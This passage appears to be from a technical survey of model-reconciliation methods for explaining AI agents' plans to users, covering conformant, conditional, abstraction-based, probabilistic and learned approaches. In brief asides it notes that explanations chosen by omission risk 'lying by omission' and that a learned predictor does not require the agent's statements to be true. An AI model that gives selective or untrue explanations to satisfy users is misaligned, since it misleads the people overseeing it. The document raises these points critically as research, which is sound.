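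When the agent was certain that the user knew none of the three facts, T was the minimally complete explanation (MCE). Here T works only half the time, because a user who already knows about the crouch will think Fetch's plan omits it. The best single update is now A, which would be useless to a user who knows neither T nor C.

The likelihood formula multiplies the probabilities as if the items were independent, which is doubtful for beliefs. Someone who read about the crouch in Fetch's manual probably read about the tuck too. If everyone who knows C also knows T, and their individual probabilities stay at 0.5 and 0.8, then the user knows both with probability 0.5, only T with probability 0.3 and neither with probability 0.2. The robustness of A then drops from 0.9 to 0.8.

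### Explanations that work for every candidate

An explanation with a robustness of 1 is called *conformant*. In the example, T with A and C with A are both conformant. Whether an explanation is conformant doesn't depend on the probabilities, as long as none of them is zero, so an agent that can list what the user might believe doesn't have to estimate how likely each possibility is.

Finding an MCE for each candidate and then choosing among them or combining them may not work, because an update that helps one candidate can spoil another, as T does for a user who knows only C. The agent needs to test each explanation it considers against all the candidates, and with $2^k$ candidates that could mean $2^k$ calls to an optimal planner for each one.

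Sreedharan and colleagues get by with two models:

- The most permissive model, $M_{max}$, makes the goal as easy to reach as possible. It includes every possible fact in the starting state and every possible added effect, and leaves out every possible precondition, deleting effect and goal fact.
- The most restrictive model, $M_{min}$, does the opposite in each respect.

If the agent's plan is optimal in $M_{max}$ and can be carried out in $M_{min}$, it is optimal in every candidate. Any plan that works in some candidate $M_i$ also works in $M_{max}$, where there are fewer obstacles, so no candidate can contain a cheaper plan than the best one in $M_{max}$. And if the agent's plan works in $M_{min}$, it works in every candidate. So for every $i$,

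$$C(\pi^*) = C^*_{M_{max}} \le C^*_{M_i} \le C(\pi^*),$$

and all of these must be equal. The argument needs each action to cost the same in every candidate, so the method can't handle doubt about what the user thinks an action costs.

The two checks rule out different explanations. If the agent explains only A, the user in $M_{max}$ knows neither T nor C, so the three-action plan without a tuck still looks best and A fails the optimality check. If the agent explains only T, Fetch's plan is optimal in $M_{max}$, but in $M_{min}$ the user also knows C and thinks the plan leaves out a crouch, so T fails the second check.

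The search is the A* search for MCEs, run on a pair of models instead of one. It applies each update to both models and stops at the first pair that passes the test. For each pair, it calls the optimal planner once, on $M_{max}$. Checking the plan in $M_{min}$ is quick because the program only has to step through the plan's actions.

Sreedharan and colleagues compared this in 2018 with finding an MCE for each candidate separately, and their 2021 article gives the same times:

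| Candidates | One by one | Conformant search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 4 | 42 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 8 | 196 seconds | 117 seconds |
| 16 | 936 seconds | 292 seconds |

With 16 candidates, the conformant search took less than a third as long as the other method. It also produced one explanation that works for all of them, while the other method produced 16 that might be inconsistent with each other. However, the conformant search's running time more than doubled with each extra possible item.

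Conformant explanations are closely related to monotonic explanations, which stay complete whatever else the user learns. An explanation that is monotonic for the candidate model that differs most from the agent's also works for every other candidate, because each of the others is the same model with some of the differences already corrected. In the Fetch example, the two shortest conformant explanations are the two minimally monotonic explanations (MMEs) found earlier. In general, a conformant explanation can be shorter than an MME, because it only has to allow for what the user might already know, not for everything they could learn later.

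### Asking before explaining

A conformant explanation may tell the user things they already know. In a search-and-rescue example, a robot is unsure which of four things its commander believes: that the first path is clear, that the second path is clear, that the robot can use its hands, and that clearing rubble requires hands. The commander could therefore have any of 16 combinations of beliefs. The conformant explanation tells the commander that the robot can't use its hands, that clearing a passage requires them, and that one of the paths isn't clear. The commander already knew that clearing a passage requires hands. Sreedharan and colleagues worry that redundant information will annoy people and lower their trust in the robot.

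One remedy is to penalize updates about uncertain items, so that the search uses them only when necessary. Another is to ask the user, through a *conditional explanation*, which is a plan for a short conversation. At each point the agent either gives an update or asks whether the user believes some possible item, and what it does next depends on the answer.

For Fetch, the agent could first find out whether the user thinks the robot must crouch before moving. It then explains A if they do and T if they don't. Either way, one update is enough, whereas a conformant explanation needs two.

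The wording of the question matters, though the formal model doesn't account for it. In the published example, the robot asks the commander whether she is aware that a path has collapsed, which tells her about the collapse if she didn't already know. In the Fetch example, this kind of question would ruin the explanation. A user who answers no to "Do you know that Fetch has to crouch before it moves?" has just learned C. If the agent then explains T, the user knows T and C but not A, and Fetch's plan looks broken. The agent would have to ask something more neutral, such as what Fetch needs to do before it can move.

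To find conditional explanations, the agent searches a tree in which a question splits into two branches, one for each answer. Every branch has to end in a complete explanation. The usual algorithm for such trees, AO*, adds up the costs of both branches, which makes questions look expensive even though the user will only ever follow one branch. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore discount the costlier branch. If the two branches cost $h_1$ and $h_2$, together they count as

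$$\min(h_1, h_2) + \gamma \max(h_1, h_2),$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A low $\gamma$ favours questions that might lead to a very short explanation, at the risk of a long one if the user gives the other answer. For Fetch, the question about crouching counts as $1 + 1 + \gamma$, against 2 for explaining T and A outright, so at any $\gamma$ above zero the search would choose to explain both facts without asking.

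The 2018 paper also raises an ethical concern. The robot can say less by finding out what the user doesn't know. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that this might count as "lying by omission", though they note that people are selective too.

### Trading length for speed

Both searches can be slow, so the same researchers added an *anytime* version, which finds some explanation quickly and can go on looking for a shorter one. The agent follows one sequence of updates as far as it can, assuming an answer whenever it reaches an uncertain item. Once the plan is optimal under these assumptions, the agent asks the user whether they hold. If they do, it has its explanation; otherwise, it discards everything that conflicts with the user's answers and continues searching.

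The 2021 article tests all three methods on thirty problems, ten each from BlocksWorld, Logistics and Rover, with three uncertain items per problem. A program answered the questions, using a randomly altered model as the user's beliefs. The anytime version found its first explanation in 5 to 29 seconds, while the conformant search took from 2 seconds to 29 minutes. The anytime version was faster on 26 of the thirty problems, but its quick explanations were often poor. On 20 problems, its questions and updates together outnumbered the updates in the conformant explanation, and on one BlocksWorld problem it gave nine updates when two were enough.

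The results for conditional explanations are less encouraging than Sreedharan and colleagues suggest. They write that asking the user questions produces shorter explanations whenever possible. This is fair if only updates count, since the conditional explanation had fewer updates than the conformant one on 17 of the thirty problems and never had more. But if answering a question takes as much effort as hearing an update, the conditional explanation required more effort from the user on 19 problems and less on only four. On two of those four, the agent didn't ask anything, so the saving didn't come from asking. Conditional explanations also usually took longer to find.

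Whether an agent should ask the user a question depends on how the effort of answering compares with the annoyance of hearing something twice. The experiments involved no people, so they can't show which is worse.

### One explanation for several users

The same method lets an agent explain its plan to a group whose members believe different things. *Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) showed how to merge the members' mental models into one annotated model, in which an item is known if every member's model contains it and possible if only some do. A conformant explanation for the merged model then works for every member.

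In their example, a robot has to collect tools from a human teammate inside a damaged building and then survey a location. A human commander is outside. Both humans wrongly think that one passage is clear and another is blocked. The teammate also wrongly thinks that a third passage, on the robot's way to its target, can't be used. So each expects a different meeting point or route from the one in the robot's plan. The robot gives both humans the same three updates, one for each passage. The commander doesn't need the update about the third passage, because she already thinks it's clear.

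Separate explanations would be shorter for some people, but Sreedharan and colleagues point out that teammates who hear different accounts may become confused and lose trust. They leave the decision to the designer because the best choice depends on how the team works.

Merging has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. The annotated model covers every combination of the items on which people differ, including combinations that nobody believes. Suppose one user knows only T and another knows only C. A alone would explain Fetch's plan to both of them. But the merged model also includes a candidate who knows neither, and A alone doesn't work for that candidate, so the search returns two updates instead of one. For a small group, the agent could avoid this by testing each explanation on the users' actual models.

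### Where the probabilities could come from

Robustness is only as reliable as the list of candidate models and their probabilities. If the user's real model isn't on the list, an explanation can have a robustness of 1 and still fail.

*Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) proposes learning the probabilities from conversation. The agent starts with a uniform distribution over all the models that the shared vocabulary can express, then updates it as the agent and user exchange arguments. Each argument carries a probability representing how likely the user thinks it is to be true, which the agent uses as evidence about which model the user has.

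Another approach is to avoid estimating the user's beliefs at all. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026), which is about one party taking over a task from another, objects that a system built around a model of the recipient would depend on an "unverifiable estimate", and that its outputs could only be judged against further assumptions. The paper's own system instead reconciles reports about the state of the task and tracks where each piece of information came from. It keeps the idea that a report should be a targeted update.

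This objection is weaker against an agent that can ask questions, since it can use the answers to check its estimate of the user's model. It's stronger against the experiments on annotated models, where the researchers made sure the user's real model was always among the candidates.

### Users who are unsure

Each model in a set of candidates still treats the user as certain. The user either believes that moving requires a crouch or doesn't. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2025) represents degrees of belief by giving each statement in the user's model a weight. The more of these weighted statements a possible state of affairs satisfies, the more probable it is. A statement on its own has a probability of 0.73 if its weight is 1 and 0.95 if its weight is 3. The agent's own model is still certain.

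An explanation has two parts, the statements $\epsilon^+$ that the user should accept and the statements $\epsilon^-$ that they should give up. If $\varphi$ is the conclusion to be explained and $P_h$ is the user's probability, the explanation must satisfy

$$P_h(\varphi \mid \epsilon^+) > P_h(\varphi) \quad\text{and}\quad P_h(\epsilon^+ \mid \neg\epsilon^-) > P_h(\epsilon^+).$$

Accepting the new statements has to make the conclusion more probable, and giving up the old ones has to make the new ones more believable.

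In the article's example, an office robot delivers a package by the longer of two corridors. Its supervisor thinks that the shorter one, corridor A, probably isn't crowded, and that the robot could get through a crowd anyway. The robot explains that corridor A is crowded and that it would probably get stuck there. This raises the supervisor's probability that the robot doesn't take corridor A from 0.4 to 0.7. Giving up the belief that the corridor isn't crowded raises the probability of the explanation itself from 0.15 to 1.

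Vasileiou and colleagues measure the *explanatory gain* by adding the logarithms (to base 2) of these two improvements:

$$\log_2\frac{0.7}{0.4} + \log_2\frac{1}{0.15} \approx 0.8 + 2.7 = 3.5.$$

(The article prints 3.04, which doesn't follow from its probabilities.) Most of the gain comes from making the explanation believable, not from making the robot's choice more probable.

Explanations are ranked by their gain plus a bonus that grows with $P_h(\epsilon^+)$ and $P_h(\epsilon^-)$. The first term favours statements that the user already finds plausible, which makes sense. But the second term raises an explanation's score the more firmly the user holds the belief they would have to give up, which seems backwards if the explanation is supposed to be easy to accept.

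It's also unclear whose uncertainty the numbers describe. The article justifies them by noting that people hold beliefs with varying degrees of certainty, but its formal assumptions treat them as the agent's uncertainty about the user's model. A 0.4 could mean that the supervisor is 40% confident in a belief, or that the agent is 40% sure the supervisor is convinced of it. The mathematics is the same, but the agent should behave differently, because only in the second case could it resolve the uncertainty by asking a yes-or-no question.

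The program first finds the most probable situations in which the conclusion holds, keeps the agent's statements that are true in all of them, and runs the hitting-set method on those statements. The users' models in the tests lacked between 10% and 50% of the agent's statements. Within a limit of 500 seconds, the program solved 24 to 28 planning problems and timed out on 9 to 13 in each of five test conditions. It solved slightly more of them than the version without probabilities. On random logic problems it solved fewer, because finding the most probable situations took too long.

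### When two people disagree about wet ground

Under that definition, any increase in the user's belief counts, so an explanation that raises the supervisor's belief from 0.1 to 0.2 would succeed even though they still think the robot is probably wrong. Tang, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reconciliation via Cost-Optimal Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, instead require the explanation to change which side the user favours. Their framework also lets the agent be unsure.

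They write both models in ProbLog, a language that combines facts that have probabilities with rules that have none. In their example the agent's model contains:

- Rain has a probability of 0.7.
- The sprinkler is on with a probability of 0.7.
- Clouds have a probability of 0.3.
- If it rains, the ground is wet.
- If the sprinkler is on, the ground is wet.

The user's model has only two entries. Rain has a probability of 0.3, and if it rains, the ground is wet.

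A *scenario* settles whether each relevant fact is true, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those choices. Let $S_M(q)$ be the probability of the most probable scenario in model $M$ in which statement $q$ is true. (The paper calls this scenario the "most probable explanation", or MPE, which has nothing to do with the model patch explanation.) Two models are inconsistent about $q$ if they favour opposite sides:

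$$S_{M^R}(q) > S_{M^R}(\neg q) \quad\text{but}\quad S_{M^R_h}(q) < S_{M^R_h}(\neg q),$$

or the other way round.

Clouds don't affect whether the ground is wet, so only rain and the sprinkler matter in the agent's model. Its most probable wet scenario has both, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Its only dry scenario has neither, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The agent therefore favours wet ground. The user's wet scenario has probability 0.3 and the dry one 0.7, so the user favours dry ground.

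The agent can edit the user's model by changing the probability of a fact, adding a fact, adding a rule or deleting a rule. New values and rules must come from the agent's model. Each kind of edit has a penalty, and the best explanation is the set of edits with the lowest total penalty that makes both models support the same side.

If all edits count equally, the best explanation for the wet ground is a single edit that raises the user's probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.7. The wet scenario then has a probability of 0.7 and the dry one 0.3. (The paper's formula is correct, but its prose describes a change from 0.7 to 0.3.) The agent could instead tell the user about the sprinkler. The most probable wet scenario would then be a day without rain and with the sprinkler on, at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, compared with 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for dry ground. This also explains the wet ground, but it takes two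 edits because the user needs both the fact and the rule.

### Why 0.5 is the threshold

Tang and colleagues prove a theorem that makes the search much easier. They list every set of conditions that together make $q$ true. For the agent, either rain or the sprinkler can make the ground wet. The theorem states that $S_M(q) \ge S_M(\neg q)$ exactly when every condition in at least one of these sets has a probability of 0.5 or more.

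Because the facts are independent, the most probable scenario is the one in which every fact takes its likelier value. If $q$ is true in that scenario, no scenario without $q$ is more probable. This happens if at least one way for $q$ to come about requires only conditions that are each more likely than not. In the user's model, the ground can get wet only through rain, which has probability 0.3. Raising that probability to 0.7 makes rain more likely than not, so the ground is wet in the most probable scenario.

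A change in probability can matter only if it crosses 0.5. If the agent thinks the probability of rain is 0.9 and the user thinks it is 0.6, the agent has no reason to mention the difference.

This test can disagree with how people would ordinarily describe their beliefs. Suppose a user thinks there are three independent ways for the ground to get wet, each with a probability of 0.4. The probability that none of them happens is 0.6³ = 0.216, so the user thinks the ground is wet with a probability of 0.784. But each way has a probability below 0.5, so by the theorem the user counts as favouring dry. The most probable wet scenario has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144, which is less than the dry scenario's 0.216. If the agent also thinks the ground is dry, the two models count as consistent and the agent explains nothing, even though the user is fairly confident that the ground is wet.

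The opposite error is also possible. If $q$ requires two conditions, each with probability 0.6, the user counts as favouring $q$ despite giving it a probability of only 0.36. Comparing total probabilities would avoid both errors, but the 0.5 theorem would no longer apply.

### Searching for the cheapest edits

The theorem shows that persuading someone of a claim is easier than talking them out of it. If the agent favours $q$ and the user doesn't, the agent only has to give the user one way for $q$ to come about whose conditions are all likely. It never needs to delete a rule, and it can ignore new rules whose conditions the user finds unlikely. If the user favours $q$ and the agent doesn't, the agent has to undermine every likely way for $q$ to come about.

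A single change of probability may undermine several of these rules at once, so the agent looks for the fewest changes that together undermine them all. This is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Tang and colleagues use A* search, with an estimate based on set cover of how many more changes are needed, and speed it up in two ways. A greedy version repeatedly picks the change that undermines the most remaining rules. A weighted version multiplies the estimate by a number $w$, so that the search heads more directly for a solution. The weighted version uses at most $w$ times the minimum number of changes, and combining the two uses at most $w(1 + \ln n)$ times the minimum, where $n$ is the number of relevant rules in the user's model.

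They tested these on random pairs of models with 10 to 1,000 facts and half as many rules, and stopped each run after ten minutes. The edit costs came from a user study and were all close to 1. With 10 facts, a plain A* search was about as fast as the improved one. The gap opened quickly after that:

| Facts | Plain search, user doubts $q$ | Improved search, user doubts $q$ | Improved search, user wrongly favours $q$ |
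|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.3–4.4 seconds | about 0.04 seconds | about 0.03 seconds |
| 100 | mostly timed out | about 0.04 seconds | 0.04–8.8 seconds |
| 1,000 | mostly timed out | 0.2–0.3 seconds | mostly timed out |

In the last case, with 1,000 facts and a user who wrongly favours $q$, only the search that was both greedy and weighted usually finished in time. It took between 1 and 19 seconds on average.

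The costs differ even more than the times. With 1,000 facts, the average cost of convincing a user of $q$ was 0.98, or about one edit. The cost of talking them out of $q$ was between 57 and 80. The program can find such an explanation in seconds, but a user is unlikely to sit through dozens of corrections about one question. The random models may exaggerate the problem, since all of their hundreds of rules bear on the same question, and few real beliefs have that many independent grounds.

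The framework also assumes that the agent knows the user's whole model, an assumption the work on annotated models was trying to avoid. That model must now include a probability for every fact. Tang and colleagues leave learning such models from users' feedback to future work. In practice, the user will often be unsure about the task, and the agent will have no reliable way to tell how unsure.

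## Users who think in different terms or in less detail

A user can also leave out whole aspects of a task. Someone supervising a rover on Mars may never think about its battery, and someone watching a program play a video game would not understand the raw memory values the program works from. In these cases the user's picture is coarser than the agent's or uses different concepts, so comparing the two models item by item no longer works well.

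### Leaving facts out

*Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) represents a less expert user by an *abstraction* of the agent's model, a version with some facts missing. In the simplest method, from *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021), the agent deletes every mention of a fact from the starting state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of all actions. If $\Lambda$ is the set of deleted facts, a state $s$ becomes $s \setminus \Lambda$ and an action's preconditions become $pre(a) \setminus \Lambda$.

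Deleting facts can only make a task look easier. The abstraction has the same obstacles as the agent's model or fewer, so any plan that works in the agent's model also works in the abstraction. This kind of user therefore never thinks the agent's plan would fail, but thinks that other plans, which in fact fail, would work.

The possible abstractions form a *lattice*, with the agent's full model at the bottom. Each step up removes one more fact. The agent doesn't know where in the lattice the user's model is, but it can infer this from the user's question.

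### Two questions for Fetch

Suppose a user of Fetch may never have thought about whether its hand is tucked or whether it is crouched. The user could then have any of four models, depending on which of these facts they think about. The table shows in which of these models two suggestions from users would work.

| Facts in the user's model | "Pick up, move, put down" | "Pick up, crouch, move, put down" |
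|---|---|---|
| neither | works | works |
| only "crouched" | fails | works |
| only "tucked" | fails | fails |
| both (Fetch's own model) | fails | fails |

Only a user who thinks about neither fact could make the first suggestion, and explaining either fact would refute it. To explain "tucked", Fetch needs two updates: moving requires a tucked hand, and tucking provides one. To explain "crouched", it needs three, because both tucking and crouching make the robot crouch. Sreedharan and colleagues prefer explanations with fewer updates, so Fetch explains "tucked".

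The second suggestion could come from a user who thinks about crouching, or from one who thinks about neither fact and added the crouch unnecessarily. Fetch doesn't have to decide which, because "tucked" refutes the suggestion either way. In general, a detail that refutes a foil in an abstract model also refutes it in every more detailed one, since further details only add obstacles. The agent therefore needs to consider only the most abstract models in which the foil works.

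This also avoids the weakness of Fetch's minimally complete explanation, which a later discovery about crouching could undo. Here the agent explains a fact together with everything that affects it, so the user learns both things about crouching at once. The method doesn't assume that the user can find optimal plans, only that they can follow their own suggestion to the step where it fails.

A user's question can show how much they already know. In the 2021 article, a rover returns to its lander to recharge before it samples a rock. A naive observer asks why it didn't drive straight to the rock. An engineer might instead suggest driving straight there and charging from the solar cells before sampling, and explaining the battery to the engineer would then add nothing new. In a 2018 demonstration, a real Fetch robot putting away groceries left a jar of sugar for a human to shelve. A naive user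 who asked why learned that the robot couldn't reach the shelf. An expert who proposed a particular grip learned that gripping the jar that low would make the arm hit the table.

The basic method assumes that the user's model is incomplete but contains nothing false. The 2021 article extends it to users who also hold mistaken beliefs.

### Refuting several suggestions at once

If a user has several foils in mind, the agent looks for the lowest-cost set of facts that refutes all of them. When the agent follows a fixed plan step by step, whether a fact holds depends only on the actions that add or delete it, so any plan that fails does so because of a particular fact. Two facts together therefore never refute a foil that neither refutes alone, which makes choosing the facts another set-cover problem.

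A greedy method works well in practice. The agent repeatedly picks the fact with the lowest cost per foil newly refuted. If one fact can refute at most $k$ foils, the standard guarantee is that the result costs at most $1 + \ln k$ times the minimum. (The 2018 paper prints $\ln k$, which would make the explanation free when there is only one foil.)

Sreedharan and colleagues tested this in 2018 on five standard planning domains, with 30 problems in each, and dropped a random half of the kinds of fact in each domain. Refuting a single foil always took just one kind of fact. In Rover, that meant 3.6 updates on average, compared with about 169 to explain everything the user lacked. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it meant 51 out of 221, so even one kind of fact can be a lot to take in. With four foils, the greedy method's explanations were 1% to 7% larger than the smallest possible, and in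 Rover the method took 49 seconds instead of 204.

*Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) uses the same lattice when a task has no solution. The agent adds facts to the user's model, such as where the rocks are and how they restrict the robot's movements, until that model has no working plan either. This should be much easier to understand than Sarwar's lists of failing routes, because one fact can rule out many routes.

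Leaving facts out can also help someone who knows them all but can't work through their consequences. *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, by Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, uses simplified models to help such users.

### Explaining in the user's own concepts

To build a lattice, the agent needs facts expressed in terms the user understands. A program that learned to play a game from screen images or memory values has no such facts. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) get the terms from the user instead. The user names concepts that seem relevant, and for each one the agent trains a *classifier*, a program that learns from examples to recognise whether the concept holds in a given state.

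Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a character has to jump over a skull to reach a key. A user asks why the character didn't just walk left. The agent can test this in the game and see that it fails, but it has to find out which of the user's concepts accounts for the failure:

1. It lists the concepts that don't hold in the state where the move failed. These can be negative, such as "the skull is not on the left".
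2. It tries the same move in other states near those in the plan and the foil.
3. Whenever the move succeeds, it crosses off every listed concept that doesn't hold there, because a precondition has to hold whenever the action works.
4. It reports a concept that is still on the list.

The agent explains that the character can move left only when the skull is not on the left. A similar search handles foils that work but cost too much. In a version of the game where the character can attack the skull, the agent explains that attacking costs at least 500 when the skull is on the left. The agent's plan costs 20.

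If the agent crosses off every concept, the user's vocabulary can't explain the failure, and the agent can ask for more concepts. A concept that survives only because it nearly always holds is harder to detect, so the agent also estimates the probability that a surviving concept is a real precondition. For one Montezuma foil, the correct concept was so common that this estimate reached only 0.51.

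The search found the correct concept in every test, including tests with concepts that students had suggested after playing Sokoban. In a 2020 study, students played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. The 23 who received concept-based explanations after a mistake took an average of 44 seconds to finish. Another 25 saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image that matter most to an agent, and took an average of 134 seconds. This was a fairly weak test of concept-based explanations, since one group read the rule they had broken and the other saw a highlighted region that included the switch.

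Sreedharan and colleagues describe the method as model reconciliation with an empty mental model. The agent uses the user's words but doesn't estimate what the user already believes. Their book connects this to the lattice. Under some simplifying assumptions, a model learned from an incomplete list of concepts is an abstraction of the true one. The agent can use it to refute some foils, and a foil that it can't refute this way is a sign that a concept is missing.

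### Predicting the effect of a statement

Another option, when the agent has no model of how the user sees the task, is to learn directly how people react to explanations. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) give the agent a list of statements it could make and a learned predictor. For each step the agent takes, the predictor estimates whether the user would expect that step after hearing a given set of statements.

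If $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the steps and $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of statements with cost $C(\mathcal{E})$, the agent chooses the set that minimises

$$C(\mathcal{E}) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - L(t_i, \mathcal{E})\bigr).$$

Here $L(t_i, \mathcal{E})$ is 1 if the predictor labels the step as acceptable to the user and 0 if it labels the step as surprising. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the agent will say to prevent one surprise.

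Each training example combines a step from the agent's own behaviour, a random set of statements, and a person's label for whether the step makes sense. The labellers never have to write down what they believe or work out what the agent should do.

The researchers ran simulations in three small grid worlds: Taxi, Four Rooms and a warehouse. They created each artificial user by changing three parameters of the agent's model, such as a goal location or the chance of slipping. The predictor was a decision tree, which classifies examples through a series of simple tests. They trained it on about 900 examples per user in Four Rooms and the warehouse, and about 220 in Taxi. They report that even this simple predictor could easily learn the artificial users' labels.

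They then recruited 45 people online to watch the warehouse robot. It made a detour with a fragile box to station 1, where fragile boxes must be inspected and the robot recharges. The participants could see that its battery was full, but nobody had told them about the inspections. After the first run, they received statements from a set of seven, one at a time and in random order, and labelled the robot's steps in further runs. The researchers excluded seven people who saw nothing odd in the first run. For the other 38, the decision tree scored 0.935 in cross-validation, which tests a predictor on examples held back from training.

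That score is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't compare it with a predictor that always guesses "normal", which might do almost as well if most steps looked normal. All participants had also read the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence about users with different backgrounds.

The formal definition requires the agent to explain both that the box is fragile and that fragile boxes go to station 1 for inspection. However, the predictor selected the second statement as sufficient, presumably because people inferred from it that the box must be fragile. A minimally complete explanation can therefore be longer than people need, because the formal mental model changes only where the agent updates it.

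The method needs new labels for each task and each kind of user, and it assumes that the order of the statements doesn't matter. It also lacks a safeguard in the original definition, which requires every update to agree with the agent's model. The predictor only estimates whether a statement will satisfy the user, and Sreedharan and colleagues point out that nothing in the method requires the statements to be true.

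### When the user wants something different

A user can understand how a task works and still disagree with the agent about what matters. In *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search*, Kraske, Saksena and colleagues (2023) look for this kind of disagreement. A *POMDP* (partially observable Markov decision process) models a task in which the agent can't see the exact state and keeps a probability for each possible one. The agent chooses actions by their expected total *reward*, a number for how good the results are.

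They write the reward as a weighted sum, $R(s,a) = \phi^T \beta(s,a)$, where $\beta$ lists the features that matter and $\phi$ gives their weights. The user is assumed to understand the features but to weight them differently. When the user suggests an action $a_h$ in place of the algorithm's action $a_a$, the program looks for the smallest change to the algorithm's weights $\phi_a$ that would make the suggestion at least as good:

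$$\min_{\hat{\phi}_h \ge 0} \lVert \hat{\phi}_h - \phi_a \rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad Q^{\hat{\phi}_h}(b, a_h) \ge Q^{\hat{\phi}_h}(b, a_a).$$

$Q^{\phi}(b,a)$ is the expected total reward of taking action $a$ under weights $\phi$, given the probabilities $b$.

In one example, a company has two repairpeople and three customers with faulty heating or cooling systems. A long delay carries a penalty of 250 at location 1 and 125 at each of the others. The algorithm sends both repairpeople to location 1, and the user suggests sending one of them to location 2. The program estimates that the user gives location 1 a weight of 0.68 instead of 1, and leaves the other weights almost unchanged. It can then tell the user that they seem to give the penalty at location 1 about 70% of the weight the algorithm gives it.

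One suggestion is weak evidence for that. As Kraske and colleagues acknowledge, many weightings would lead to the same suggestion, and theirs is only the one closest to the algorithm's. Which weighting is closest also depends partly on scale. The penalty at location 1 is twice as large, so changing its weight by 0.1 shifts the totals more than the same change elsewhere would, which makes location 1 a likely place to find the apparent difference.

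The user might also have the right priorities but a wrong belief about repairs. In the example, the second repairperson fixes a fault nine times out of ten, so sending both partly guards against a failed repair. Someone who thinks one visit always works would make the same suggestion, and a remark about their priorities would not correct that belief. The example is a proof of concept with no user study. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an earlier system, RARE, that also corrects a collaborator's mistaken reward function and was tested with people.

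### Language models

An agent built on a language model has no written list of preconditions, effects and costs to compare with the user's mental model, so the searches for minimally complete and monotonic explanations can't run. Some of the other methods could still work. A predictor of users' reactions needs only the agent's steps, some candidate statements and people's labels. The concept search needs somewhere to try out actions, which a coding agent may have in a test copy of the software.

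The explanation is no longer guaranteed to come from the model the agent planned with. Suppose a coding agent backs up a database before changing it and says the change would fail without a backup. Someone can check this by making the change on a copy. But even if the statement is true, the test doesn't show that it was the agent's reason.

Language models could also help a planner choose among equally short explanations, some of which may be much more plausible than others. Caglar's dissertation, *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems* (2025), uses language models to steer the search towards more likely changes. It tests a language model on its own, before an ordinary search, and after one. The experiments with GPT-4 covered 564 problems in five domains, each requiring a repair to a model so that an unsolvable problem became solvable or a failing plan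 became executable. Choosing what to tell a user is the same kind of search, but it also depends on what that particular user is likely to have wrong. Besch and colleagues' wheelchair robot is closer to this task, since it uses a language model to guess the relevant difference from the user's question.

### Reconciling records instead of beliefs

*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, from August 2026, addresses a case where estimating the user's beliefs looks hopeless. When a worker hands over an unfinished task, the successor may not be known yet, and nobody can ask them anything before the report is due. It's also hard to predict what information they will need. The researchers therefore compare the computer's log with the outgoing worker's notes, since both are available.

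Thirteen students each played a ten-minute game loosely based on a nurse's shift. They fetched items for five patients, carried messages between rooms, and took a memory test halfway through as a distraction. They then had five minutes to write a handover report. The game logged movements and deliveries but no conversations, so only the students knew what the patients had asked for.

The system turns both sources into short facts, such as who is in which room, and marks each fact as confirmed by both, found in only one, or disputed. It removes outdated facts, and a language model writes the report from the rest. The researchers compared five reports for each session, 65 in all. They scored each report by how much searching it would save a successor and how much effort its errors would waste, but no successor took over a task.

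With GPT-4.1 mini, a small older model, the median results were:

| Report | Search cost saved | Cost of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own | 159 | 136 |
| Reconciled log and notes | 549 | 46 |
| Language model given both sources directly | similar to reconciled | 180 |
| Log only, through the same system | less than reconciled | 0 |

Reconciling the sources clearly reduced errors. But the students' notes had drawbacks as well as benefits, because the system couldn't check anything in them that the log didn't cover. On a combined score that counts misinformation three times as heavily as missing information, the log alone did better than the log and notes together, with a median of 275 against 370 (lower is better).

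The advantage over direct prompting disappeared when the researchers repeated the comparison with GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model. The combined cost of the direct reports fell from 773 to 203, slightly below the 233 for reconciled reports from the same model. In the paper's discussion, the researchers still call it an open question whether a frontier model would match the system on misinformation, but their results suggest that one already does on this task. The remaining argument for the structured system is that people can see where each fact came from and which facts are in dispute.

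The study makes a good case against guessing at the beliefs of an unknown successor, but it still uses what is in effect an empty mental model. The students were told to assume that the successor knew nothing about the game, and the scoring is based on a successor who starts with no information. That is reasonable for a stranger but would produce a tedious report for a colleague who left the same ward eight hours ago.

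The students' own reports also point towards keeping one. On average, 35% of their clauses passed on strategy and experience, such as which rooms to check first. The researchers describe this as a judgment about what a successor would still lack even if they could see the whole state of the task. Their system mostly leaves this material out, and their scoring doesn't count it.

A record of the state can't correct a misunderstanding of how the task works, either. A perfect log would show that Fetch has the block and that its arm is tucked. A user who doesn't know that the robot might otherwise topple could read the whole log and still wonder why Fetch tucked its arm.

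## Explaining a little at a time

An explanation can contain the right facts and still fail because the user gets them all at once. Suppose someone is supervising a rover while doing other work, and has to take in five corrections before the rover sets off. By the time the rover reaches the action that the fourth correction explains, the supervisor may have forgotten that correction. The search for a minimal explanation can't account for this because, as Chakraborti and colleagues note in the 2017 paper, it treats the updates as a set with "no sequentiality". An agent that delivers the set in pieces has to choose the order and timing of the pieces and how much control to give the user.

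### Halfway through an explanation

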